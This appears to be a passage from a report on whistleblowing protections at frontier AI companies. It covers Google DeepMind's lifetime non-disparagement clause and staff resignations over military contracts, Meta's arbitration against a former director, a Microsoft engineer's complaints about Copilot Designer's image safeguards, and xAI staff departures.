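The unflattering answers are the easiest to believe. xAI said that its policy sets no deadlines and names no forms of retaliation, although it had nothing to gain from saying so and could have skipped those questions. Unless SpaceX has since replaced the policy, outsiders can be fairly confident that it lacks these details.

Google's answers are harder to assess because nearly all of them are favourable and nobody outside the company can compare them with the internal policies. Google has some reason to be accurate, because FLI publishes the answers and a dismissed employee's lawyer could ask a court or tribunal to compare them with the policies. Still, the person who fills in a survey may read a vague clause generously, and a list of options leaves no room for exceptions a policy might contain.

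The policies described may also cover only some of a company's staff. FLI asks companies with different policies in different regions to describe the one that covers most of their frontier AI employees. Google does not say which policy it described, so an engineer at Google DeepMind in London cannot assume that the 90-day deadline applies to her.

Even an accurate answer to a survey of written policies describes only the rules. Sen and colleagues note that a company may allow anonymous reports even though the facts in a report can identify who made it, and that a company may forbid retaliation but never punish it. The survey would not detect either problem.

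An independent review with access to the policies and case files could check what the policies say and how they are applied. Shareholders of Google's parent company, Alphabet, have voted on a proposal for one, according to PRI's *Report on Whistleblower Policies and Practices*, an entry in a database of shareholder resolutions. Under the proposal, the board would oversee a third-party review of how effectively Alphabet's whistleblower policies protect human rights, and publish the results without confidential information. The proposal received 10.38% of the votes. Support among ordinary investors was probably higher, since Alphabet's founders hold shares with extra voting rights.

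## What happens to staff who speak

A whistleblowing policy can promise an employee protection while her employment contract forbids her to criticise the company. She usually signs the contract long before she has anything to report. If she speaks up, her managers can act on her warning, ignore it or enforce the contract. In 2026, Google DeepMind staff disclosed a good deal about their contracts and their managers' conduct.

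### Google DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism

On 3 November 2026, The Washington Post reported that some contracts at Google DeepMind in Britain forbid staff to criticise the company publicly, even after they leave. The newspaper had seen one such contract, in which the ban had no end date, according to Spider's Web's *Google rozwija potężną AI. Pracownicy żądają prawa do ostrzegania* (2026). The number of people who have signed such contracts is not known.

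The dispute began with Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who resigned in October. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes her telling the BBC that "in principle" she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar clauses. Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some referred to Orwell's *1984*.

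One employee told the Post that even if the clause is "not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people", as Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. British law overrides the clause where it would block a protected report, and a court might refuse to enforce it in other cases, but an employee would have to risk a lawsuit to find out. Liguori had been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but she told Breese (2026) that "being sued by Google is different", in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*.

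In the week of the Post's report, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise it after leaving. A spokesperson told the Post that Google had recently removed the part of its standard contract that extended the ban beyond employment. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "We've always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". Staff want Google to amend existing contracts too.

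That request seems reasonable, and Google could meet it with a short written waiver, which would give up little if the company does not intend to enforce the clause. A former employee who relied on the executive's assurance could cite it in court, but later managers could withdraw it for future cases. The assurance also does not help current employees, including new hires, who apparently remain barred from criticising Google in public until they leave.

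Employers commonly restrict what their current staff say in public. Spider's Web points out that a critic inside a company can misjudge a risk or lack the wider business context. But Google could answer such a critic publicly, and the argument doesn't justify making the ban last for life.

Breese credits Liguori with getting Google to back down. The executive's assurance came about two weeks after Liguori resigned, which is consistent with this, but the change to new contracts may have come earlier. Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (9 November 2026) mentions the assurance but no change to existing contracts.

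### How the clause fits Google's survey answers

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, Google answered that its non-disparagement clauses limit only public disclosure. The institute gave Google 9 out of 10 for exceptions to such clauses. The answer and the score can both be accurate, because a ban on public criticism leaves staff free to go to a manager, the board or a regulator, and the score reveals little about how long the ban lasts. Google may also have had its American contracts in mind when it answered.

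Suppose the engineer whose managers stopped her biological weapons test after five days works for Google DeepMind in London. If the clause works as Google describes it, she can take her concern to the board or a regulator, but she can't tell an interviewer that Google tests its models too hastily, even if she relies only on published documents. British disclosure law might protect her if she gave a newspaper specific information about a likely danger, but it is much less likely to protect a general opinion about her employer.

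Much of what the public could learn from a former safety researcher is opinion of that kind, such as whether managers take the risks seriously or whether a rival is more careful. Liguori told the BBC that "talking about facts is not criticizing". A court might agree, depending on the wording of her contract, but a non-disparagement clause can cover true statements too. The clause is also a reason to doubt the full marks FLI gave Google for protecting disclosures to the media.

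### Objections to Google's military work

Liguori resigned in ethical protest at what Google had chosen to do with its technology, whereas a safety warning is about harm a system might cause because its developer has not tested or controlled it well enough. She told Ette Media that AI may be most dangerous when it works exactly as designed. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Biddle (2026) similarly contrasts her with researchers who have quit over fears that AI might turn against humanity.

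Her own project used AI to route electricity more efficiently. She objected first to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing deal that Google and Amazon signed with Israel in 2021. In August 2025, after returning from maternity leave, she asked to discuss it in a team meeting, but a senior manager refused. She then posted news articles about the deal in internal channels. She told Breese that posts containing the word "genocide" were deleted under a rule against "aggressive language". Google has said that its work for Israel does not involve secret or especially sensitive military tasks connected with weapons or intelligence.

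In April 2026 Google signed a contract that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent it and has since published an account of the attempt. The effort began in February, when Turner emailed the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud about the company's work for US immigration authorities and got no reply.

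When the Pentagon began pressing AI companies to accept all lawful uses, Turner raised the matter in a Google DeepMind discussion channel, where the post drew more than 125 heart reactions. A petition to Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, gathered about 250 signatures in a day or two. Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who passed it to senior policy staff. According to Turner, nothing came of it. Senior managers had insisted that Google would not sign, and Turner had warned them that it would.

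Turner then resigned. This was also mainly an ethical protest, since Turner objected chiefly to autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The account is Turner's own, and Turner acknowledges that readers cannot check its descriptions of private conversations. But Fortune (2026) quoted a post Turner wrote while still at the company, which said that Google "can't veto usage" under the contract. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned in October, later told the BBC much the same.

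More than 600 Google employees signed an open letter against the Pentagon deal, according to Fortune (2026), but Google signed it anyway. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* reported that staff learned of it from news stories they shared in group chats. The closest Google came to announcing it was a note in an internal newsletter from Kent Walker, its president of global affairs. Walker wrote that Google strongly supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI", but did not mention that a deal was coming.

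OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products. Google's managers had good reason to expect that refusing would lose them business. They could also argue that an elected government should decide which lawful uses it makes of a product it buys. Google told the BBC that it reviews all public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes checking them against its AI principles.

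According to Transformer, those principles once included a 2018 promise not to design or deploy AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed both prohibitions in February 2025, although Hassabis said in an interview afterwards that "nothing's changed about our principles". Before that change, an employee could have reported the Pentagon contract as a possible breach of company rules. By 2026, her objection was mostly a disagreement with management about a lawful contract, which Google could ignore without breaking any promise in its whistleblowing policy.

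In May, Google DeepMind staff represented by the Communication Workers Union demanded an end to the use of Google's AI by the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military. As part of their union drive, they also called for independent ethics oversight and protection for whistleblowers. An independent ethics body would give staff somewhere to challenge legal decisions that they think are wrong, which an ordinary whistleblowing policy rarely does. Google was still defending its military work when Liguori resigned in October.

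Others left before her. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a Google director resigned over the Pentagon contract in June. Two Google DeepMind researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned in September to warn about safety. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Chughtai said AI progress may be outpacing alignment research, and that Engels said advanced systems could cause serious harm in five years. Kirsch resigned both in protest and as a warning. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was inadequate for military use now and for building superintelligence safely later.

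Google employees objected to the Pentagon contract for months but did not stop it. Turner thinks the campaign may have made the Pentagon more hesitant, but outsiders can't verify this. Google made a concession on the non-disparagement clause within two weeks of Liguori's public resignation, but giving up a military contract would have been a far larger one.

Liguori, Turner and Kirsch all chose to leave, so their cases are weak evidence of retaliation. But Liguori told the BBC that people at Google are "scared of retaliation and putting their career at risk". Google replied that it has dedicated channels for concerns and strict policies against retaliation "of any kind". Two older disputes may help explain the fear. In December 2020, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru left after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said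 it had accepted her resignation. In April 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against Project Nimbus, saying they had disrupted its offices.

### Meta

Meta has gone further than Google by enforcing a non-disparagement clause. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy, published a critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Within days Meta obtained an emergency arbitration order that barred her from promoting it. The order was based on a severance agreement she had signed in 2017, and she faces a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta has said that the figure comes from that agreement and that, as of September 2025, it had not made her pay anything.

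Wynn-Williams says that Meta dismissed her after she complained of sexual harassment by her boss. Meta says it dismissed her for poor performance and toxic behaviour, and that an investigation found her allegations unfounded. Later, in April 2025, she told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta had briefed Chinese officials on AI and that its Llama models had helped China's AI development. Meta called her testimony "divorced from reality".

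FLI judged that this kind of enforcement undermines Meta's written whistleblowing policy. FLI is probably right about the effect on staff, because an engineer at Meta who reads that the company forbids retaliation also knows that it took a former director to arbitration over a book. Technically, Meta can enforce a severance agreement without breaking the policy, because a memoir is not a report to a compliance office or a regulator. The arbitrator's order did not decide whether the book was true.

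A leak about Meta's chatbots had a quicker effect. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed the chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Reuters did not reveal who supplied the rulebook, so this may not be a case of whistleblowing by staff. If an employee did supply it, then a safety warning made through the press worked.

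### Microsoft

In December 2023, Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI image generator behind Microsoft's Copilot Designer. Jones first reported the problem internally, and Microsoft said to take it to OpenAI. Jones then published an open letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI to withdraw the model, but deleted the letter after Microsoft's legal department demanded it.

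In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. According to CNBC, which saw the letters, Jones said Copilot Designer produced violent and sexualised images, including some in response to harmless requests. Jones wanted Microsoft to take the product off the market until it had better safeguards, and to change its age rating in the meantime.

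Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had robust internal channels for reporting them. It had earlier said the technique Jones reported did not bypass the safety filters in its own image products. Within days of the letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked some of the prompts Jones had complained about. Microsoft left the product on the market, and Jones still worked there when the letters became public.

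Jones got a partial fix only after three months and considerable publicity. His case also shows that internal channels are weaker when one company sells another's model, because each company can send the person raising the concern to the other.

### xAI

There is no well-documented public case of an xAI employee reporting a dangerous model through the company's own channels and then describing what happened.

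The best-known leak is about "Project Skippy", which Business Insider described in July 2025 from internal documents and messages. xAI had asked more than 200 employees to record videos of their faces to help train its Grok models to recognise expressions. The consent form gave the company perpetual rights to use the recordings. Some employees worried about what xAI might do with their likenesses, and some refused to take part. The leak suggests that at least some staff could refuse, but because the dispute was about privacy and consent, it offers little guidance to someone with evidence that Grok could help build a weapon.

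In February 2025, Benjamin De Kraker, an xAI engineer, posted a personal ranking of AI models that placed the unreleased Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's. He resigned, saying xAI had told him to delete the post or be fired. This too was a workplace dispute, but a company that reacts so strongly to a mild opinion about performance may not welcome harsher criticism about safety.

Some departures seem to be connected with safety. In January 2026, CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had recently left, though they did not publicly say why. The next month a former employee told The Verge that safety was "a dead org" at the company. This is weak evidence because the source was anonymous and had left the company, and it doesn't show whether anyone had formally reported a concern.

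### What the public cases leave out

A reporting channel is of little use to employees who have never heard of it or don't trust it. AIWI's interviews with insiders suggest that both problems exist, and many of those interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. Liguori's description of fear at Google is consistent with this. AIWI does not break its findings down by company, so they can't be used to compare how much staff at Meta and xAI trust their hotlines. Some of the people interviewed may also distrust a channel they have never used.

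The public cases are also skewed towards failure. If the engineer reported her unfinished test and her manager restored the missing nine days, she would have no reason to resign or call a journalist, and her confidentiality clause would probably stop her from telling the story. The company would be unlikely to announce that it had nearly released a model too early. Google, Meta or xAI could have settled many such reports or hardly any, and outsiders would not know. The figures on US securities whistleblowers have the same bias, because people whose employers fixed the problem had less reason to go to the regulator.
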